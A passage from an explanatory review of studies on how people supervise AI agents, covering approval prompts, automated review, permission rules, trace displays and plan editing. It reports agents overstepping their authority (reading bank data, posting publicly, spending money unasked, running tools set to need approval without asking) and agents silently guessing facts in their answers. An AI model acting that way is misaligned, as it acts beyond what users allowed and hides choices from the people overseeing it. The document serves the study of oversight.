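About five testers in six approved a dangerous command even before they had seen many prompts, so habituation can't explain most of those approvals. A likelier reason is that the testers had nothing to lose. The files weren't theirs, and anyone who assumed that a test environment contained nothing valuable might reasonably have approved the command. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, so the test could either overstate or understate how often people approve dangerous commands in real work.

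The study also did not measure how often reviewers blocked harmless commands. A reviewer that blocked every command would score 100 percent and be useless, so a fair comparison needs that rate too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from earlier in 2026, reports that automated review wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from its own staff's sessions, so that version was evidently not blocking everything. Anthropic gives no matching figure for the testers.

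Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the post announcing automated review as the default. The programmer Simon Willison commented the next day that confirmation fatigue is real and that constant requests for approval clearly don't make people safe. He also pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's accompanying claims about resistance to attacks.

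An accountant supervising the invoice job would have much more at stake than these testers, but may not recognize a command that someone who tests software would clearly see as dangerous. The experiment involved no payments, emails or contracts, so it gives little idea of how often office staff would catch a bad request in a field they know.

### A simulated day outside software

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people and actions closer to office work. Yan recruited US residents through an online testing service, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and analysed 113 participants after applying exclusion rules registered in advance. Participants received $10 and took about 11 minutes on average.

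All participants supervised the same simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The assistant sorted out the inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. The user's stated goals required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget, which nobody had asked the assistant to do. The screen described each action in plain language, with the recipient, amount or data involved, so participants did not have to interpret a command.

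Yan compared three ways of giving permission. With per-action approval, participants allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. With automated review, a model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight run and referring ten to the participant. With standing rules, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

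| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent on permissions, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40 percent but let more overreach through. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95 percent confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). That is about 1.4 extra unrequested actions per person. Standing rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The assistant still completed most of the required work in every group.

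The rules did not clearly save time either. Choosing them took about half a minute, which offset much of the time saved by having fewer prompts, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Yan notes that the setup time would matter less over weeks of use.

People in all three groups felt equally in control, and their ratings of effort, uncertainty and understanding did not differ reliably. An employer that asked staff whether they felt in control of their agents would therefore have missed the weaker protection.

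### How overreach got past the standing rules

A standing rule settles a decision in advance only if it allows or forbids the action. The 35 participants wrote four rules each, and of these 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four categories, so they still had to decide case by case whenever a rule applied.

This caution had a drawback that participants could not have foreseen. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any required work. Ten people chose "never", while another 23 chose "ask" and later approved 32 of the 46 requests they received.

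With 35 people and seven overreach actions each, the standing-rules group faced 245 overreach actions in all:

| What the rule did | Actions | Went through |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask" sent the action to the person | 199 | 133 |
| "Allow" let it run automatically | 15 | 15 |
| "Never" blocked it automatically | 31 | 0 |
| Total | 245 | 148 (60%) |

People in the standing-rules group approved 133 of the 199 requests they saw, or 67 percent. The per-action group approved 40.3 percent of the same kinds of request. At that rate, the standing-rules group would have approved about 80. Adding the 15 that ran automatically gives 95 of 245, or 39 percent, almost the same as under per-action approval. By this estimate, the automatic decisions did no net harm, and the extra overreach came from what people approved when asked.

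The calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of what would have happened. Everyone in the per-action group saw all seven overreach requests, but people with standing rules saw only those they had set to "ask". Someone who dislikes sharing private data would have chosen "never" and so would not have been asked about it. The people who were asked may therefore have been more willing to approve than the per-action group.

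That selection probably explains only part of the gap. If the standing-rules group had been asked about all 245 actions and had been as willing to approve overreach as the per-action group, it would have approved about 99 of them. Even if all 99 had been among the 199 requests that people saw, the approval rate would have been 50 percent, well below 67 percent.

Yan first assigned participants to groups at random, then recruited more people for only the standing-rules group because it was small. These later recruits might have differed from the other participants. However, among the 94 participants originally assigned at random, standing rules blocked 25 points less overreach than per-action approval, so the extra recruitment does not seem to have produced the result. Only 16 of those 94 had standing rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

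The pattern held for each of the seven actions. This table gives the share of requests that people approved:

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
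| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Nearly everyone allowed the airport call, and many people would probably consider it helpful. Without it, the approval rate falls to 32 percent under per-action approval and 61 percent under standing rules, so the gap does not depend on that one debatable case.

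Yan's data cannot explain why people with standing rules approved more. They do not appear to have rushed, since they spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight in the per-action group. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had dealt with the risk, so each prompt seemed like proof that the system was working. To test this, a researcher could show all participants the same prompts and tell a random half that their own rules had triggered the prompts.

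Participants' earlier answers did not predict their approvals very well. Before the simulated day, Yan asked them whether the assistant should ever do certain things by itself. When an overreach request matched an earlier answer of "never", people with standing rules still approved it in 24 of 56 cases. They may have changed their minds once they saw a specific request, or approved something they would have refused in principle.

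Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. The lounge pass purchase was simulated, but it would have cost $25 of the user's own money, so the user was entitled to approve it. Employees often don't have that freedom. An accounts clerk who lets an agent open the payroll folder to "help with the budget" may be granting access that only the head of finance can grant. A careless approval in an office can therefore break someone else's rule, which wasn't possible for Yan's participants.

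### Spotting danger and judging authority

The results of the two experiments appear to conflict. People stopped fewer than 14 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, but 60 percent of the agent's overreach in Yan's when they had to approve every action. Automated review did much better than people in Anthropic's experiment, while in Yan's it blocked slightly less overreach than people did by themselves.

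This is partly because automated review had a different role in each test. In Anthropic's test, it made the decision. In Yan's, the model flagged all seven overreach actions and referred them to the participants, who approved 46 percent. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, no overreach would have gone through, but it would also have blocked the airport ride and two deletions that the task required.

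The two groups also had to judge different things. Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command in a long series, which mainly takes attention. Yan's participants could easily understand a request to buy $12 travel insurance and see that it would do little harm, but they had to judge whether the assistant should be making the purchase at all. Someone paying full attention could still approve it because insurance sounds sensible.

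Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, while Anthropic planted only one dangerous command in each session. The older research on watching for faults found that people catch a larger share of faults when faults are frequent, so Yan's 60 percent is probably too high for an agent that rarely oversteps.

Models also have trouble judging what a user has authorised. Anthropic examined cases that automated review had missed and found that in most of them, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. This judgement can be hard even without time pressure. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests whether agents stay within their authority, and its automated judge could treat something as within scope when a human reader took the request more narrowly.

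Users can make the judgement easier by stating the limits of a task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu and Zhang (2026) ran about 7,500 trials of ordinary requests with four coding agents. When they removed the statement of what the user had authorised, the rate of overreach rose by 12 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. The title of *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) indicates that the statement also helps the reviewer.

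In the invoice job, the employee might write that the agent may read a particular folder and the purchasing system, may create one payment file, and may not contact suppliers or change their records. Both studies concern code, but writing such limits requires no technical skill. Qu and Zhang warn, however, that agents given explicit limits may follow the wording instead of working out the boundaries for themselves. So an employee who forbids emails to suppliers cannot assume that the agent will also avoid messaging them through a web form.

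Permission settings seldom capture this distinction. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, who cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it, as well as whether the settings allowed it. The study recommends that software separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. A prompt could then show the accounts clerk that the agent has permission to open a folder but that the task doesn't mention that folder.

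### Judging an action by what it completes

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) covers 15 systems that pause for approval, most of which request approval for one command or call at a time. The person approving may then be unable to tell what earlier steps have set up.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and email an outside auditor only the totals. The agent instead copies individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it would break the instruction.

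The proposed approval screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. It also shows the combined effect of the request and the steps behind it, in this case that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The reviewer can open the records behind that statement. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction. The facts come from separate software that records what the agent did, because the agent's own account might be wrong.

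Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests involving email and calendars, documents or purchasing, and should have refused half of them.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
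| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence was associated with a further drop in harmful approvals, from 39 to 29 out of 120, but the adjusted difference could plausibly range from 20 points better to 4 points worse. People decided a few seconds faster with the consequence screen than with the log. When a harmful request depended on a link across several earlier steps, people approved seven out of 30 with either screen, perhaps because one sentence is too little to explain a longer chain of events.

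More careful review also stopped more legitimate work. If only ten requests in 1,000 were harmful and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would refuse about three more harmful requests with the consequence screen than with the short description, but also about 58 more legitimate ones. People who rarely saw a harmful request would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds, so the actual numbers could be quite different. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

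The time each review takes limits where an office could use such a screen. At 33 seconds each, reviewing all 1,200 of the invoice agent's tool calls would take 11 hours, but a single review before the payment file goes to the bank would be easy to justify. A screen that traced where the file's contents came from could show the employee that the agent had copied an account number from an invoice instead of from the company's supplier records. Any accountant could act on that without reading the agent's script.

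The screen can show only the consequences that the recording software detects. In a separate test, that software caught 107 of 120 violations, or 89 percent, and did worse when part of the record was missing. A confidently worded but incomplete statement might encourage overreliance, because the reviewer would assume that the software had already found the consequences. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately wrong statements to see whether people catch them.

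### The case for and against asking every time

Per-action prompts let people see the actual recipient, amount and file before they decide. A rule written in advance about "sending information" has to cover both an RSVP and a public post. Yan's participants blocked the most overreach when they decided on every action, and 18 decisions took them less than two and a half minutes. That is a reasonable amount of time for a short task with several consequential steps. Anthropic acknowledges that people who carefully approve each action may lose some protection by switching to automated review.

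Prompts also show people what they are authorising. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents, including Claude Cowork and Codex, in May and June 2026. They found that the main alternative to frequent prompts was automated review that users could barely see or control. In Claude's chat product, a tool set to "Needs approval" sometimes ran without asking or notifying the user because a model had inferred permission from the request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Anthropic's newer "Always ask" rule addresses this for accounts that have it.

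The main argument against prompts is that people get too many of them. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people overwhelmed by permission requests granted too much, so they regard the heavy use of prompts in commercial agents as a high risk.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the person answering the prompts is also the person who wants the work done. In the invoice job, every "deny" delays work that the employee has to finish by a deadline. Accountants would recognise this as a weakness in separation of duties, and asking the same employee more often cannot fix it. A colleague with no stake in the deadline can refuse more easily.

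An agent can pause for approval at selected steps, rather than at every step or not at all. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model for deciding when it should pause. The model accounts for the chance that each step goes wrong and the time a person needs to check the work, find a mistake and have the agent redo the later steps. The chance of at least one mistake grows quickly with the number of steps. In one test task, filling an online shopping cart, each step was 87.5 percent reliable, so the agent would complete all eight steps without a mistake only about a third of the time.

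In one experiment, 48 people from a university community supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants finished in 229 seconds on average when the agents paused at chosen points, 13.5 percent faster than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Four in five preferred the pauses. Pausing saved about 29 percent of the time when the agent made an early error, but added 4.5 percent when the error came late.

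Zhou and colleagues measured time, so their results do not establish that people catch more errors this way. Their model also counts only time, so a company would need to change it before using it for payments, where a rare mistake may cost far more than the hours needed to redo the work. Still, the result on early errors supports checking the invoice agent's matching rule on the first few invoices, before the agent repeats a mistake across all 400.

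Better rules could remove some of the remaining prompts. Yan suggests that software show people which future actions an "ask" rule would require them to approve, and offer narrower rules based on their past approvals. If the finance employee keeps approving reminders to the same supplier contact, for example, the software could propose allowing messages to that address while still asking about any new one. For reversible actions, Yan also suggests a short countdown to cancel, followed by a chance to undo, which would suit a calendar change but not a bank transfer.

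## Experiments on following and checking an agent's work

An agent can give a wrong answer even when a careful person would have approved every action it took, so researchers have also tested whether people notice mistakes while an agent works or when they check its finished work. Most of these experiments use web searches, shopping or code rather than the work of lawyers, accountants or operations staff.

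### Magentic-UI, the interface under test

Microsoft Research built Magentic-UI, an open-source interface for studying how people and agents work together (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The user types a request, the agent proposes a plan in ordinary sentences, and the user can rewrite the plan. The agent starts work only when the user accepts it.

The screen then splits in two. One half lists the steps of the plan, with the agent's actions under each step, and collapses each step once it is finished. The other half shows a live view of the agent's web browser, which the user can take over at any time, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus. The interface also keeps screenshots, so the user can later see the pages the agent visited. A side panel lists other tasks under way and marks those that need an answer.

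The developers labelled each type of action in advance by whether it requires the user's approval. Uploading a file always does, and scrolling never does. A second model determines whether actions in between, such as clicking a button, require approval.

Magentic-UI therefore puts most of the controls found in commercial office agents on one screen, so if its users miss errors, the lack of a control is unlikely to be the reason.

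Mozannar and colleagues first used a language model to play the user and measured how much the user's help improved the agent's accuracy. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, the agent alone answered 30.3 percent correctly. With a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each question, it answered 51.9 percent correctly, although it asked for help in only 10 percent of tasks. Real users are often less attentive than a simulated user, which reads every message and has no other work to do, so this result indicates how much an attentive person could contribute.

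### Mistakes that real users left in place

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. In the first, they watched 12 employees of a large technology company supervise three tasks at once. All 12 were familiar with agents but new to Magentic-UI.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
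| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or had a technical fault. The grading was also generous, since only one of the five recipe lists that passed was fully correct.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. With the recipes, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetizer section. One participant noticed that a recipe was missing and decided that five out of six were good enough. That was reasonable for recipes, but a lawyer reviewing contracts for a company purchase could not accept a similar omission.

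Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if the answer seemed odd. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants also found the trace repetitive and wordy, and one said that the code in it could overwhelm people without a computing background.

Mozannar and colleagues quote the same participants on the same tasks, so the two papers evidently describe the same sessions. Their paper also reports that the interface scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire and that three-quarters of participants found it easy to use.

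Mozannar and colleagues also found that, on a set of web tasks the agent performed alone, it took a median of 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed, probably because it was trying one approach after another. The interface did not make use of this difference, but a supervisor with little time could start by checking the jobs that took unusually long.

### Where the aquarium answer goes wrong

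The aquarium task was to work out how much two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying passes instead of day tickets for four visits in a year. The saving is four times the cost of a day's tickets, minus the cost of the passes. The hard part is getting the prices right. In six participants' attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

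The agent also had to guess whether the family lived in Washington State, because residents pay less. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In a similar task involving a children's museum, the agent consistently assumed that the family were residents. The museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website required visitors to tick a box to claim residency. The agent seems to have taken the easier option on each site, without knowing where the family lived.

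The result is hard to question, and an example with invented prices shows why. Suppose a day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for the five-year-old, the two-year-old enters free, and the passes cost $300 in total.

| Prices the agent uses | Four visits | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Full price for everyone | $440 | $140 |
| Youth ticket guessed at $20 | $400 | $100 |
| Resident discount of $5 on each paid ticket | $380 | $80 |

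All three savings are plausible and the arithmetic is correct each time, so repeating the calculation would not reveal the mistake. The agent also follows the same sensible steps each time, finding the ticket and pass prices, multiplying and subtracting. Similarly, the invoice agent that pairs thirty invoices by value still opens each invoice, looks for an order and records a match. In both examples, the error is inside a step, so a summary of the steps leaves it out.

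### A flowchart, citations or a list of requirements

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next compared three shorter ways of presenting a trace. They made each version by hand, so the results are about the designs, not a model's ability to produce them.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. For the aquarium, one box might read "find daily ticket prices", without showing that the agent had guessed the youth price. The citation display explained the answer in a few sentences, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A reader might find that no screenshot supported the youth price, but only if they thought to click on it.

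The specification display put the process in the background and listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, such as a current price for each family member. It marked each requirement as met or not. Below that it listed the agent's assumptions, which for the aquarium could include "the family does not live in Washington" and "the youth price is an estimate". Of the three displays, only this one would show the guess to someone who wasn't looking for it.

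Twelve employees, eight of them from the earlier sessions, judged finished answers using all three displays. They could always open the full trace.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23. Each display came with different questions, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. People also spent over two minutes longer per answer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, which may have helped them as much as the list did.

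Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. Others felt reassured just because evidence was there, sometimes without opening all the screenshots. But participants also used the process to find real errors, and several felt lost when a display separated the answer from the steps behind it. Removing the process from the display entirely would therefore also cause problems.

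### A faster check that caught no more errors

For their controlled experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the matching text and screenshot. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found the information, or a red cross if it had found something contradictory. Twelve new participants from a large technology company each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong.

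The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary. For example, when people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface. Dividing the difference of 1.18 points by the scores' typical variation around their averages, about 1.35 points, gives about 0.87. Small samples tend to exaggerate such ratios, so Hedges' g multiplies this one by about 0.96. The published value is 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In this paper, a negative value means that the new interface gave the lower figure.

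| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

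Three of the intervals include an effect of zero, so the new interface may have made no difference to accuracy or speed. The interval for the effect on confidence only just excludes zero, and it was calculated as if each judgement came from a different person, when some came from the same person.

The improvement in accuracy amounts to only two more correct judgements out of 48 for each interface. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new one may have helped them find errors sooner but did not help them find more. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers, which people using the ordinary trace had sometimes rejected.

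Worryingly, confidence also rose among people who missed an error, from between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident to nearly "quite confident". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. The researchers had based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. Nine of the 12 participants checked parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and people who did so often missed errors elsewhere.

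Participants could also open a browser and answer the question themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Some said they would not make that much effort in everyday life. If so, people would catch fewer errors with either interface in ordinary use.

A working product would have to produce the list of assumptions automatically. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether automated monitors can find important choices an agent did not reveal to its user, and locate the evidence for them. If a monitor missed the guessed youth price, people might trust the answer more because the list was short and tidy. Two participants in the Microsoft experiment were wary of such lists and suspected that details were missing.

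### Visible failures and silent ones

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a defect that still passed the available checks. They recorded people's actions, gaze, and physical signals such as heart rate.

People easily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they felt highly confident. Many did check, but some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it and misread it.

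The same can easily happen outside programming. Checking the payment file's total, for example, would not expose the thirty invoices that the agent paired by value, but listing every invoice without an order number would. To think of that check, the finance employee needs some idea of what could have gone wrong, and an experienced accountant is more likely to have one than a programmer. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test that difference, since they used only Python programming tasks.

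### Taking part in the plan and the execution

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people do better if they take part earlier instead of only checking finished work. They recruited 347 people online for six simulated everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and planning a trip to Japan. They analysed the results of 248, after excluding people who failed attention checks and four whose plans were unusually poor. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed.

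Some participants could edit the plan before work began, some could check and correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table gives the share of tasks that ended with a correct result.

| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
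| Set alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Involvement helped when it gave people access to the step containing the error. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so the task failed unless someone split the step. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not fit the request, and only people who checked the execution could correct that. More than three-quarters of the people who checked still got a wrong result.

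Editing also lowered the quality of all three sound plans on average, and significantly fewer people got their alarms set correctly. Taking part required more mental effort and left people less confident.

It did not improve their judgement of when to trust the agent. He and colleagues counted trust as well calibrated if a person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one, and people in all four groups did so roughly half the time. Those who could not edit the plans said they trusted the flawed ones in 79 to 97 percent of cases. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

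This seems inconsistent with the behavior of Claude Code users, who reject 39 percent of the plans they see. Programmers working on their own projects know what they want and have to live with the result, while the online participants were doing tasks for an imaginary user. But the online participants often objected too. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, yet the plans got slightly worse on average. In the Microsoft sessions, people usually edited plans to add their own preferences. An accountant might likewise reject a plan because of a report's format but miss a matching rule that leaves out quantities.

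Some of the flaws He and colleagues used would also be hard for any newcomer to see. "Buy euros, then sell dollars" is a sensible instruction in English and fails only because of a rule in the software, which participants had learned in a short tutorial. Expertise in finance would not have helped, so this part of the experiment is weak evidence on whether accountants can spot a flawed accounting method.

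Even when the agent had a plan of the highest quality, it got 235 of 717 cases wrong. It ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, so the failure rate should be far lower now. Users still have reason to check the result as well as the plan, because a sound plan doesn't guarantee a correct result.

A spreadsheet experiment comes closer to office work. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built PISTA, a Microsoft Excel agent that works in steps and waits for the user whenever it changes data or formulas or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, it explains the step, highlights the affected cells and displays the formula. The user can ask a question or correct that step alone. After a correction, PISTA redoes the later steps that depend on it and keeps the earlier version for comparison.

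Sixteen people compared PISTA with an equally capable agent that lacked these features. Sabouri and colleagues report that users caught errors they would have missed in a review of the finished spreadsheet, and felt like co-authors. In principle, the guessed youth price would be easier to spot when the agent enters it than after it has become part of a total. However, feeling like a co-author could make people less critical of the final version. Accountants have a second person approve payments for a similar reason.

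The number of stops also matters. Eight people who tried an early version on a warehouse restocking task found that very small steps disrupted their work and large ones were hard to check. Five of them also hesitated to make corrections because they could not tell what else would change.

### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

An agent that collects invoices or books travel will encounter dark patterns, which are page designs meant to steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. A page might have a pre-ticked box for data sharing or add an extra item to the cart. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 such pages. Each of the 22 participants handled eight pages alone and watched a recording of Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, handling the other eight. Participants could let the recording continue, pause it or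 abandon the task.

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when watching the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item added to the cart | 70% | 100% |
| Box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% |

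People avoided 10 of the 16 manipulations more often when they watched the agent than when they worked alone. Nobody fell for four of the others in either condition, and people fell for the remaining two more often when they were watching. Each percentage comes from roughly ten people, so one person can shift it by about ten percentage points.

Part of the improvement is due to the agent. When Operator worked by itself, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and paused to ask the user about the other five. On those 11, at least 90 percent of the people watching it also avoided the manipulation. People did worse on the five where Operator left the decision to them, with avoidance rates ranging from 25 to 82 percent.

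Participants also avoided some traps because they often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them but left the work undone, and an employee with a deadline would be less free to stop.

Watching also narrowed people's attention to the item the agent had selected, and they overlooked the rest of the page. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66 percent of tasks when watching and 59 percent when working alone. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. The effort they put into understanding the agent left less for examining the page.

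Tang and colleagues suggest putting the explanation on the web page itself, next to the item the agent is considering. They also recommend that an agent offer a choice when several options are reasonable. Participants were happy to have the agent fill in forms but wanted to make decisions about money themselves.

### Following several agents at once

Most people do not want to watch an agent the whole time. Several of the Microsoft participants said they would leave it running and do something else, and one felt that constant watching "defeats the whole purpose". Some found it hard to work out what had happened while they were away, and two wanted a summary of where each task stood.

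*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a screen for following the work of several agents. A coordinating agent divides a request into goals and assigns them to other agents. For a trip, the goals might be a flight, a hotel and an itinerary. The user confirms the goals before work begins and afterwards sees mainly whether the agents have met each one. If two goals conflict, for example because a flight lands after an evening show has started, the screen marks both and suggests repairs, and only the affected work stops.

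The software also scores each goal by multiplying the share of desirable conditions that the agents have met by a chosen weight, then adding the share of essential conditions met. With a weight of 0.5, a result that meets three of four essential conditions and both desirable ones scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, while a result that meets all four essential conditions and neither desirable one scores 1. Because a result that misses an essential condition can score higher than one that meets them all, a supervisor should rely on the separate indicator of whether the agents have achieved the goal.

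OrchVis is still a proposal, and Zhou leaves tests with users to future work. The design may well save people from reading long traces, but it hides the steps of any goal the software marks as achieved, and those steps could include the invoice agent's thirty bad matches.

### Professionals and the work they know

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research on oversight is mostly theory or controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. The experiments above are such controlled studies, and their participants were rarely responsible for the kind of work they were checking.

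| Experiment | Participants | Work they supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Three groups of 12 technology-company staff who knew agents | Web searches, an online order and price calculations |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people | Python programming |
| He and colleagues | 248 people, out of 347 recruited online | Simulated errands |
| Sabouri and colleagues | 16 people, after a preliminary study with eight | Spreadsheets |
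| Tang and colleagues | 22 people recruited through social media and word of mouth | Shopping, social media and video websites |

Of these experiments, PISTA is the closest to an accountant's job. A financial analyst confirmed that the restocking task was realistic, but the eight people who tried it came from computing, electrical engineering, linguistics and political science. None of the experiments had lawyers check a table of contract clauses, accountants review a reconciliation or contact-centre supervisors follow dozens of conversations.

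Professionals might do better or worse than these participants. An accountant would know the suppliers, whereas the participants were checking prices for an aquarium they didn't know. But the technology-company staff knew how agents fail and still missed many errors, and most accountants know less about how agents fail. Researchers could test this by planting eight wrong matches among 400 invoices, randomly giving accountants either the agent's trace, a list of its assumptions or only the original documents, and counting how many of the eight each group finds.

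## Interviews, workplace observation and surveys

Researchers can use interviews, workplace observation and surveys to learn why people stop reading a trace, how tiring supervision is and how people cope. They usually cannot tell how many of an agent's errors people missed. Their subjects range from first-time agent users to professional programmers. The largest surveys include ordinary office staff, but their questions are mostly about AI at work in general.

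### First-time users of commercial agents

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, compared what companies advertise AI agents for with what newcomers can do with them. They first reviewed 102 commercial agents, leaving out products for specialists such as programmers. The advertised uses fell into three groups: operating other software, producing documents such as slide decks, and finding or analysing information. Of the 102 products, 98 offered information retrieval and 36 offered automation.

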